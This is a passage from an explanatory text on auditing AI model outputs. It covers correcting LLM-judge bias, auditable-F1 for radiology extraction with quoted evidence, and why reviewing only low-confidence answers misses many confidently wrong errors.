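However, Dorner et al. prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can save more than half the human labels. The savings they measured were even smaller. A factory that uses the best available model to inspect brackets will have trouble finding a more accurate judge.

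The correction does have one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the share of errors differs between the hand-checked answers and the new batch, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case. A factory might therefore hope to measure s and f once and reuse them for every model it tries.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with shared judge error rates can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and shared error rates, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind (95 percent interval, 19 to 49 points behind). The judge separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (s − f = 0.38) than for Gemma (s − f = 0.09).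 Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before sharing error rates between them.

The correction is more reliable when the judge is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of points from different peer reviews as similar or not. On 164 hand-checked pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar, a difference of 0.84 between the two rates. The correction divides by this difference, which adds little uncertainty when the difference is so large. The researchers still had to assume that the error rates from the 164 pairs held for all 65,704.

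### Counting only answers with checkable evidence

An audit can also count how many answers come with evidence that supports them. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built small language models that extract 13 kinds of chest finding from radiology reports. For each finding, each model returns a label such as pneumonia, a status (present, absent or uncertain) and one or more sentences quoted from the report.

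A finding earns credit only if it passes three checks:

1. The status matches the human annotation.
2. A program can locate the quotation in the report.
3. A judge model, GPT-4.1, accepts that the quotation supports the label and status. The judge sees the quotation but not the rest of the report.

The second check takes very little computation, so a program can run it on every record instead of a sample. Over 99 percent of the final quotations passed, partly because the software runs the model five times, discards quotations it can't locate if others remain, and expands the rest to whole sentences. But the raw outputs on the main set of hospital reports were already 99.9 percent verbatim, so the model had learned to copy accurately.

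Yu and colleagues combine the results into a score called auditable-F1. Recall is the share of annotated findings that earn credit, precision is the share of the model's own findings that do, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the results on 200 reports from a second institution were:

| Status | Annotated findings | Recall | Precision | Auditable-F1 | Quotations the judge accepted |
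|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 439 | 81.1% | 84.2% | 82.6 | 89% |
| Absent | 354 | 27.1% | 89.7% | 41.6 | 96% |
| Uncertain | 280 | 12.5% | 33.7% | 18.2 | 42% |

The small model's three F1 scores average 47.5. The same base model without the special training scored 28.4 when given one worked example, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is over twenty times larger, scored 48.2. Coming this close to the large model is useful because the small one can run inside a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient reports elsewhere.

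The score for absent findings is low because the model left most of them out, although nearly 90 percent of the absences it did record earned credit. An auditor who sampled only the model's records would see good precision and miss the omissions. To find them, the auditor has to sample the reports and look for findings that have no record.

Uncertain findings were the main weakness. About two-thirds of the quotations for them used words such as "stable" or "unchanged" instead of expressing doubt. The human annotators had counted such wording as uncertain, but under the judge's instructions it wasn't enough, so some of the rejections reflect different definitions of "uncertain" rather than bad evidence. This difference can't explain the whole score, because the recall and precision imply that the model recorded only about 104 uncertain findings. Even if all of them had earned credit, recall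 would have been at most 37 percent.

No radiologist checked the judge's decisions, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate are unknown, and nobody can correct the 47.5 figure for the judge's mistakes. The checks also don't test faithfulness, though a reader can find the quoted sentence and assess it in seconds.

### What an audit of low-confidence answers would miss

An auditor with limited time who checks only low-confidence answers can miss most of the errors. In the bracket example, the 10,000 predictions contain 1,900 errors. Checking all 1,000 predictions with confidence below 0.60 would find 600 of them. Another 700 are among the predictions with confidence of 0.90 or more, a group that has the lowest error rate but the most errors because it is so large.

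Such an audit also puts only very wide bounds on overall accuracy. The auditor would know that 400 of the 1,000 low-confidence predictions were right, but overall accuracy could be anywhere from 4 percent, if the other 9,000 were all wrong, to 94 percent, if they were all right. Checking a random sample from the other groups would narrow this range, but more work on the low-confidence group would not.

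The share of errors made with high confidence varies by model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked small models questions about company filings and counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it, which is a different measure from stated confidence. For Qwen3-8B, 19 percent of all answers were confident and wrong, and 11 percent were unsure and wrong, so reviewing every unsure answer would have missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 5 percent were confident and wrong and 35 percent were unsure and wrong, so the same review would have missed about an eighth of the errors.

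Better signals help, but not enough to make the other checks unnecessary. Wang trained a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations to rank answers by their chance of being wrong. Reviewing the 20 percent ranked most likely to be wrong caught 45 percent of the errors, compared with 37 percent when the ranking came from the model's own true-or-false assessment of its answer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested Opus and GPT-5.5, using the model's own confidence to choose cases for human review. Reviewing between 41 and 49 percent of all cases caught about 68 percent of the errors.

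Relying on agreement between two models can also miss errors that both make. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system that set aside 367 rows for review. The system accepted another 46 rows that both judges had wrongly labeled "no match", so none of those was in the review queue.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a sounder design to check a model's decisions about data from clinical-trial documents. Reviewers examined the 40 items with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also examined 24 random items from the rest and confirmed all of them. But with only 24 checks, the error rate in the rest could plausibly still be as high as 12 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would have taken about 300 random checks with no errors.
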